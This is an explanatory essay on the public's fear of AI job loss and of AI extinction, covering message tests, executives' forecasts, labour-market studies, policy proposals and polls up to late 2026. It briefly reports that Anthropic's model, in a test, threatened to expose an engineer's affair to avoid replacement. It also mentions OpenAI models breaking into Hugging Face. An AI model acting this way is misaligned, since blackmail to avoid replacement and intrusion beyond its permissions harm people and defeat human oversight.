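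In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message three or four times on average. Jobs came first, children also scored well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

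This method gives only a ranking, because someone who would sign all six petitions, or none, still has to put one first and one last. Three messages per theme is also very few, so one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality was enough to lower the whole mental health theme's result. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

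Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike any they have known. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. Their suggestion that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction is too strong, because in an earlier study of 500 Americans and Dutch people, described in *Paper Summary*, media items about the danger raised some people's estimates of it. Some people can evidently accept the argument, but they may not act on it. In a poll that Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, most of the American voters who thought extinction likely did not count AI among their top two issues.

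One proposal is to win support by campaigning on jobs and children, then use that support to pass rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety tests, independent audits and legal liability. Its proponents concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. The jobs half of the plan has a bigger problem, because safety rules don't stop companies from replacing staff. Workers who joined the campaign to protect their jobs could still lose them even if all those rules passed, which would be a distraction of the kind Gebru and Bender complained about.

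Opponents have noticed the strategy. The letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a single survey, by Blue Rose Research, which asked people to choose between helping workers and giving technology companies incentives that let them profit "while eliminating jobs". ITIF favours automation, but it is right that such a question leaves out anyone who thinks workers and companies could both gain.

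Newer campaign advice uses both fears in sequence. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the account that worked with every group began with jobs, children, privacy and data centres, went on to the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the whole country would react. The break-in, which was both a present harm and a loss of control, had not yet happened in 2023, when Gebru and her co-authors could still call loss of control imaginary.

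## AI company leaders' predictions of job loss, 2025 and 2026

In an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He expected losses in technology, finance, law and consulting. He thought it quite possible that doctors would be able to cure cancer, the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year and the government would balance its budget, but 20 per cent of people would have no job.

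Amodei based his prediction on how businesses were using AI. Most used it to help employees with their work, but he expected them to move towards having it do the work, perhaps within two years. Axios set out the steps that he and others feared. Models would improve at more and more tasks, while the government said little for fear of alarming workers or falling behind China. Then employers would notice, almost all at once, how much they could save. They would stop creating new posts, stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their remaining staff with agents (programs that carry out work on their own).

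Axios acknowledged that earlier technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed, but said AI would arrive faster and affect more industries. That is a reason to expect a painful transition, but it doesn't explain the unemployment figures of 10 and 20 per cent. Unemployment in the United States was a little over 4 per cent. Suppose half of all entry-level office jobs disappear and nobody who loses one finds other work. Unemployment would reach 10 per cent only if entry-level office jobs had made up about 12 per cent of all jobs, and 20 per cent only if they had made up about 32 per cent. Unemployment of 20 per cent therefore seems to require heavy job losses among experienced or manual workers as well.

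The interview also brought the two fears together. Axios reported that in a test, Anthropic's newest model had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Amodei worried about democracy, which he thought depends on the leverage ordinary people get from their work being valuable. If they lost that leverage, they could lose control of their future to the machines' owners, much as Hawking had feared.

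### How the forecasts changed

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that his company would probably have an AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer, and that this would eventually reduce the need for human engineers. He was roughly right about AI's coding ability, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by June 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more optimistic, and had written that a lamplighter, whose job has since disappeared, would find today's prosperity unimaginable if he saw it.

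Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, traces Amodei's later statements. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers both the fear of superintelligent machines and the fear of mass job loss. In it, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In a passage that Axios quoted, he expected AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if progress continued.

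By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. On stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Amodei said that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the 10 per cent left to people expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out that Amodei weakened this argument almost at once by adding that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. The speed matters because customers need time to find uses for cheaper services and workers need time to retrain.

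Even with plenty of time, the effect on jobs depends on how much customers buy, as it did for the weavers. If 100 lawyers each become ten times as productive but clients buy only three times as much legal work, 30 lawyers are enough.

In June Amodei returned to his warning. Business Today (2026) quoted him as saying that AI might cause "significant enduring job loss" and that this could be "an intrinsic property of the technology". WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* reported that he also denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments and businesses to have time to adapt.

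A month later Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market. Unemployment stood at 4.2 per cent in June, and it had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. He thought this was because there was no occupation in which Claude could do every task, and people still had to direct it and catch its errors. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, at least not because of AI. He accepted that the outcome could be much more drastic if AI began to automate innovation, the runaway case that Good and Hawking described.

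### From the factory to the office

In the 2010s, people who warned about automation were often thinking of factory workers and drivers. Hawking wrote in 2016 about factory jobs that had already gone. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, argued with their critics about truck drivers. Yet their paper, "The Future of Employment", had ranked bookkeeping clerks among the workers most at risk, years before office workers became the usual example.

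Almost all the jobs described as under threat in the 2025 Axios article are desk jobs. Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide, predicted that AI would eviscerate administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30. Aneesh Raman, an executive at the networking site LinkedIn, spoke of the "bottom rungs of the career ladder", giving junior programmers, paralegals and first-year lawyers as examples. In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) presented Amodei's forecast as a threat to graduate careers. The photograph above *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) shows a man in a suit packing his belongings. These are only examples, and nobody seems to have counted such pictures the way forum members counted Terminators in 2012.

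Journalists also simplified the forecast. The opening summary of TechRadar's *Are white-collar jobs at risk from AI?* gave only the forecast's highest unemployment figure, 20 per cent. Morris (2025) told Fortune's readers that Amodei was warning their fears were "absolutely correct". The five years run from the original interview to May 2030, and headlines that restart the count make the forecast harder to check.

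The bank Goldman Sachs found that AI layoffs affected workers aged 35 and over most, with their job searches lasting about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence for part of Amodei's warning comes from three Stanford economists. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in the data each month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4-based ratings of how far language models could automate each task.

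Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10 per cent. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those occupations had kept pace with the others. The headline figure of 19 per cent therefore measures the gap between the two sets of occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

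Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group. The firms mainly hired fewer young people, and departures increased little. The falls came in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can reproduce what new graduates know from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained by practice.

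The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a decline of 13 per cent. Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that it made him consider changing his mind again. By November 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16 per cent. The later rise to 19 per cent overstates the trend, because the earlier figures allowed for changes at each firm and the latest does not. By the latest method, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in a year.

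In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, also found a gap. Among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower. Their earnings were initially 13 per cent lower, partly because they had moved into lower-paying industries.

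### The labour market as a whole

Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, asked whether Americans were changing occupations unusually fast. According to Friedman, who writes about AI and jobs, they used a dissimilarity index built from the government's monthly household survey. The standard form of this index is

D = ½ × Σ |share of workers in an occupation now − its share at the start|, added up over all occupations.

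If clerks fall from 20 to 15 per cent of a town's workers, carers rise from 10 to 15 per cent, and nothing else changes, the differences add up to 10 percentage points and D is half that, 5 per cent. This is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old pattern.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix of jobs changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT. The share of people in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from such jobs. The researchers said their method might miss a small fire on the stove but "would clearly detect if the house was burning down". EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026)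 reports that a further Yale analysis on 14 October 2026 still found no clear signal.

This is compatible with the Stanford result. Suppose young people in exposed occupations make up 3 of every 100 workers. A 19 per cent shortfall among them would then equal about 0.6 per cent of all workers, and a survey of the whole workforce could easily miss a change that small. Friedman thinks the measurement problem is more basic, because official job categories can stay the same while the work inside them changes.

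### Layoffs and business use in late 2026

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October.

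The count leaves out companies that stop hiring or that blame something else for their layoffs. It may also include companies that blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Andy Challenger suggested that "the money for those roles" is going to AI, whether or not it replaces individual jobs. Goldman's own statistical model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. Its economists also estimated that construction linked to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above the usual trend since 2022, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished. Lichtenberg's headline gives both the 208,000 layoffs and the 319,000 construction jobs, while Wilkins, writing about the same analysis a day later, mentioned only the losses.

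Only 25 per cent of American business establishments used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited by Goldman, though the share was above 60 per cent in computing and publishing. The overall figure was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

Goldman's economists estimate that AI could still displace one worker in 11, and they found that companies have usually delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). They expected a "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If they are right, many of the layoffs will come during a recession, when it will be hardest to tell which ones AI caused.

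### Why the findings differ

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, think AI's effect may be showing up as slower hiring, which can shrink a workforce without layoffs. Suppose a bank employs 100 junior analysts and 20 leave each year. If it stops hiring, it will have 80 after one year and 60 after two, but the decline won't appear in layoff data. Unemployment won't rise much either if the graduates it would have hired find worse jobs elsewhere.

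Another possible explanation is interest rates, which were rising steeply when ChatGPT appeared. Companies that had borrowed at low rates to expand may have stopped recruiting because borrowing became more expensive. Many of these were technology companies, which employ a lot of young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and when they accounted for how sensitive each occupation was to interest rates. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked. These findings make interest rates an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but they don't prove that AI was the cause.

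Researchers also measure exposure in different ways. The main Stanford results use estimates of what language models could do, while Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment company Apollo, used records of what people do with Claude. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth in highly exposed ones was 6.7 per cent lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was greatest among the lowest earners. The Stanford study found nearly the reverse, with a fall in employment but not in base pay.

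Part of the explanation may be that the two groups of researchers counted different workers as exposed. The Yale and Brookings researchers found little correlation between measures of possible use and records of Claude's actual use, so an occupation can count as highly exposed by one measure and not by the other. Edlich and Slok also looked at all ages together, which would hide a fall that affects only the youngest. The records of Claude's use are themselves biased, since programmers use it far more than most people do.

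There is good evidence that hiring of young people has weakened, although it is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent is a much larger claim, and nothing in the data up to late 2026 suggests that it is close. The forecast period has more than three years left.

### Candour, marketing or politics

Amodei told Axios that AI companies had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He expected critics to reply that he was just hyping his product, and asked them to consider what would happen if he was right. They had some grounds for suspicion, because he gave the interview after a day onstage promoting Claude's abilities, and a firm's owners would be interested in buying a program that can do the work of half their junior staff.

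The marketing explanation does not easily account for Amodei softening his message in spring 2026. Lichtenberg suggested that either Amodei had changed his mind or the alarming version had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit involving the Pentagon. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), citing Business Insider, linked the industry's gentler tone, including Altman's, to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. But Amodei repeated his warning in June, before Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic also employed McCrory, who published evidence against Amodei's timetable. This does not prove that Amodei was sincere, but it is at least as consistent with uncertainty about his forecast as with marketing.

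An attempt to shape regulation is harder to rule out as a motive. Critics accused him of this over his plan for a slowdown, and Anthropic's proposals on jobs would also apply to its competitors. But a 3 per cent tax on revenue would do little to keep out rivals, because it takes the same share from small companies as from large ones, unlike the cost of safety testing.

### Taxes, income support and retraining

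In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of about 3 per cent on the money AI companies make each time someone uses a model. Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars. The tax would raise one trillion dollars a year only if AI companies' annual revenue reached about 33 trillion, roughly what the whole American economy produces in a year.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Policy Framework*, set out possible responses for three levels of unemployment.

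| Unemployment | What Anthropic suggests |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts that can hold shares in AI companies; wage insurance; training grants; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits; payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job; rules and incentives to slow the replacement of workers |
| Above any past peak | Possibly a basic income or public investment funds, paid for by taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use; more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching |

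Wage insurance temporarily replaces part of the income people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. A scheme that covers half the difference would pay 10,000 dollars a year to someone who lost a 60,000-dollar job and found one paying 40,000. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes get people back to work, but admits that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It also calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed. Short courses tied to particular employers have done better. Dimon, who also favours government help, conceded that American aid for workers displaced by the North American trade agreement had failed because people found the benefits too hard to get.

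Some coverage made the tax proposals sound firmer than they were. Huamani's (2026) article was headlined *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opened by saying that Amodei had called for such a tax. But he had proposed it only if demand for labour fell permanently, and Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. Anthropic made a firmer promise of 350 million dollars alongside Amodei's June essay, including 200 million for research on which policies work.

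Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends narrower help that can change with the evidence, because AI will affect some workers much more than others. This fits what economists have found so far. Anthropic's plan is weaker here because its main trigger is the unemployment rate, although Anthropic wants governments to watch pay and other signs too. Young people who cannot find a first job would receive direct payments only at the plan's second level, when unemployment is about 10 per cent. Yet the Stanford economists found a 19 per cent gap among young workers when the national rate was 4.2 per cent.

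## What surveys of the public and of AI experts show

Most surveys about AI capture a single moment, as Our World in Data points out, so they can't show whether fears have grown. The longest comparable series on both fears comes from Monmouth University in New Jersey, which telephoned 1,005 Americans in the spring of 2015, four months after Hawking's BBC interview. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Monmouth asked another 805 the same questions. One of these questions, about harm and good, dates back to a 1987 survey by the firm Cambridge Reports.

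| Answer | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Equal amounts of harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | no figure | 72% | 73% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | no figure | 44% | 55% |

Fear for jobs hardly changed in eight years, while worry that AI threatens humanity's existence rose by 11 points. The rise is very probably real, because chance could produce a gap of only about 6.5 points between the two polls, or nearly 8 if one adjusts the 2015 margin of error the way Monmouth adjusted the later one. It came before the pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, so neither can have caused it. It is impossible to tell whether Hawking had any effect, because the series began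 after his interview.

In 1987, about as many Americans expected AI to do more harm than good as in later surveys, which counts against the idea that Americans used to love AI. The share expecting more good than harm has fallen since then. The share choosing the middle answer has grown, partly because 12 per cent of people in 1987 chose none of the three answers.

### After ChatGPT

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of Americans said in June 2026 that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The 2021 question was worded a little differently, according to a footnote in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), but with the present wording the figure was still only 38 per cent in December 2022. It reached 52 per cent by August 2023 and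 has stayed within two points of that since. Almost the whole rise happened in those eight months, during which ChatGPT spread and the extinction warnings appeared, and the polls cannot separate their effects.

People under 30 are the exception, as their concern kept rising, from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. The share in this group who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 per cent in 2021 to 11 per cent.

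On extinction, the pollster YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found 46 per cent very or somewhat concerned. That November YouGov (2023) found 43 per cent, and at the end of 2024 the share was down to 36, according to MarketingProfs. It then recovered. YouGov (2025) reported 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 in June, and YouGov (2026) had it at 45 per cent in early April 2026. (The earliest polls covered all adults and the 2025 and 2026 ones only citizens, which is unlikely to account for swings this large.)

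So this fear was no more common in the spring of 2026 than three years before. After the warnings of 2023, the share fell by ten points in twenty months even as AI kept improving, which suggests that the warnings did not frighten people for good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with 40 per cent of respondents saying AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026.

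The steady total may also hide a political split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. A general scare would have raised concern in both groups. Trump called the fear a hoax that same month, which may have kept concern from rising among conservatives, but these two sets of figures alone can't show that.

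### Other people's jobs

Expectations of job loss have grown in every recent national survey series. Pew Research Center found that 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, the figure was 79 per cent, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. In Quinnipiac University's March telephone poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70 per cent expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56 per cent the previous April.

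Polls differ on whether young people are now the most pessimistic age group. In the Quinnipiac poll they clearly were, with 81 per cent of the youngest generation expecting fewer opportunities. Pew found them level with people aged 30 to 64. In Gallup's survey they were slightly less pessimistic than average, at 75 per cent, and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) also found them somewhat less pessimistic than older people. Pew and Gallup both found that young people have become more pessimistic very quickly. This is consistent with the weak hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI, though neither pollster asked people for their reasons.

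Most workers are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 64 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among people with a job, 41 per cent expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36 per cent were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. Only 2 per cent of all respondents said this had already happened to them. Quinnipiac University found a wider gap, with 30 per cent of workers concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete.

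Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac business professor, said people seem readier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. There may be some wishful thinking in this, but both answers can be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten workers if they had all expected to keep theirs.

Polls differ on whether people are growing more worried about their own jobs. The share who are worried rose from 21 to 30 per cent in a year in Quinnipiac's polling, but has stayed close to 35 per cent in YouGov's since July 2023.

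In the same YouGov survey, 45 per cent were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs and 18 per cent about it ending the human race. Obsolescence also worried more people than an uprising in the British *Scary Robots* survey. But jobs ranked only eleventh among the 15 possible harms in the YouGov survey, behind harms including faked videos, propaganda, lost privacy and a decline of human oversight. Many people worry more about other harms from AI than about the two this debate has mostly covered.

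### September 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and company heads called for a slowdown, four polls appeared within about three weeks.

The website Politico, which published its results first, polled 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams described this as fear in the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and two days later Landymore (2026) used the word "terrified" in the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But respondents who chose "moderate" were estimating a risk and may or may not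 have been afraid, and only 37 per cent chose either of the two stronger answers.

About half of the poll's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents, the danger that Bostrom and Hawking described.

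The fourth poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, covered both fears. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held this view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose between the two aims, and most supported both.

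Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), worried most about losing his job to a line of self-driving trucks running day and night. To explain a feeling about AI in general, he also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to that.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

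Anyone who lined up the 2026 polls by date would conclude that Americans had lost their nerve, recovered it and then panicked.

| Pollster or source | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Jain | May and June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
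| Quinnipiac University | September | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the variation comes from how the questions are worded. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten would not call it likely, but could well be concerned about it and might call the risk moderate. That person could be left out of Jain's 27 per cent but counted in the other three figures. The verbs also differ, and it is easier to believe that AI "could" threaten survival than that it "will" end the human race.

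The word "concerned" is ambiguous. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that YouGov's question leaves it unclear whether people should consider how likely extinction is. Some may answer that they are very concerned simply because extinction would be very bad.

Polls also differ in how many people give no opinion. YouGov offers "not sure" on the screen, and 18 per cent chose it in April, whereas only about 2 per cent gave no answer in Quinnipiac's poll. Leaving out the unsure would raise YouGov's concerned share from 45 to 54 per cent. The same difference affects questions about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February 2026, practically the same as the 64 per cent in September's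 Associated Press poll. But 16 per cent told Pew they were not sure. Among those with a view, Pew's figure is 75 per cent, so the comparison could support either no change or a fall.

Support for drastic measures can also look higher when a poll leaves out a middle option. When Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac's poll included the option of slowing down, which 47 per cent chose, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated.

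People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. In October 2025, Android Central (2025) reported a YouGov poll in which 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. In another YouGov poll about five months later, 54 per cent said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. Opinion may have shifted, but it seems more likely that many people had no settled view and found each statement reasonable when they read it.

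### Concern without priority

In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues, and about 2 per cent both named it and thought extinction likely. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who gave AI priority therefore did not think extinction likely, and presumably chose it for other reasons.

Voters in the November elections also ranked other issues above AI. Around four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top. In another survey, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI.

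These lists probably understate the fear of job loss. A voter who worries that AI will take her job can reasonably answer "the economy" and not be counted as worried about AI, whereas no other answer covers the fear that AI will cause extinction.

Poll respondents can say that human control is extremely important without ranking it above anything else, whereas picking two issues out of many means leaving others out. Jain thinks that voters treat the danger as theoretical until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares this to abortion, where ending the constitutional right was already unpopular but hurt the Republicans badly only after the Supreme Court did it in 2022. His poll offers a little evidence for this view. Voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which he considers the most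 exposed to AI already.

### Did the news make people afraid?

In Monmouth University's 2015 poll, 44 per cent of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were worried about humanity's existence, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing at all. If press coverage of warnings like Hawking's had produced the fear of extinction, people who followed AI news should have been more worried than those who ignored it.

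Education made far more difference. Only 28 per cent of college graduates were worried, against 54 per cent of people who had not gone beyond high school. Yet graduates were the most likely to have heard a lot about AI (21 per cent, against 8). The people who had heard most about AI were the least worried about jobs. Of this group, 55 per cent thought AI would hurt jobs and the economy, compared with 78 per cent of those who had heard nothing.

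By 2023 the share who had heard a lot had nearly tripled, from 12 to 35 per cent, and it's tempting to suppose that this explains the rise in worry about extinction. A short calculation shows otherwise. In 2023, 52 per cent had heard a little and 13 per cent nothing. If each group had stayed as worried as it was in 2015, the total would have been

0.35 × 44 + 0.52 × 42 + 0.13 × 47 ≈ 43 per cent.

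The real figure was 55. Monmouth University again found similar levels of worry regardless of how much people had heard about AI, so the fear must have grown among both people who followed AI news closely and those who paid it little attention.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that alarming articles frighten the people who read them, but it isn't conclusive. Only about 120 people in the 2015 sample had heard a lot, too few to reveal a difference of several points. Monmouth measured how much people had heard, not how alarming it was, and people who never read about AI can pick up the idea from a friend or a film they saw years ago. The Zurich experiments did find that extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of the danger right after they read them.

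More recent polls also found more concern among people who said they knew a lot about AI. In late 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36 per cent overall, MarketingProfs reports. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 50 per cent of people who felt they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI in general, compared with 31 per cent of those who knew hardly anything. However, knowing about AI is not the same as following the news, and worry may lead people to read more about AI.

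### What the experts think

A Pew Research Center report published in April 2025 compared the public's views with those of 1,013 people in the United States who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. In August 2024, 51 per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, and 64 per cent expected fewer jobs because of it. Among the experts, the figures were 15 and 39 per cent. The experts may know better, or people who chose to work on AI may simply like it. They were more pessimistic than the public about one occupation, truck driving, where 62 per cent of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33 per cent of the public.

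In the best-known survey of specialists about extinction, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Half of those asked put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent or more. Another group was asked about the same catastrophe happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so the difference shows that wording affects researchers much as it affects everyone else.

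The wording of the question affected researchers' forecasts about work even more. Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and those answers gave an even chance by 2116. The two dates should be close together, since occupations consist of tasks, yet they are 69 years apart. They are better evidence of how hard the question is than of when it will happen, because only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and they answered before the models of the past three years came out.

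These surveys do not show whether researchers fear extinction more than the public does. A researcher who puts the chance at 5 per cent could truthfully tell YouGov that she was concerned and tell Jain that extinction was unlikely.

### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 per cent across all the countries. In South Korea the figure was 16 per cent, and most people there were equally concerned and excited.

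The polling firm Ipsos found an even wider gap in 2024. In China, 83 per cent of respondents agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. The Chinese figure may not represent the whole country, because online samples there include a larger share of city dwellers and educated people than the general population does.

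Both questions are about AI in general, so the answers don't show whether South Koreans and Chinese are calmer about extinction, job loss or both. South Koreans have also seen the *Terminator* films yet show little fear of AI, which suggests that such films alone are not enough to make a country afraid of it.
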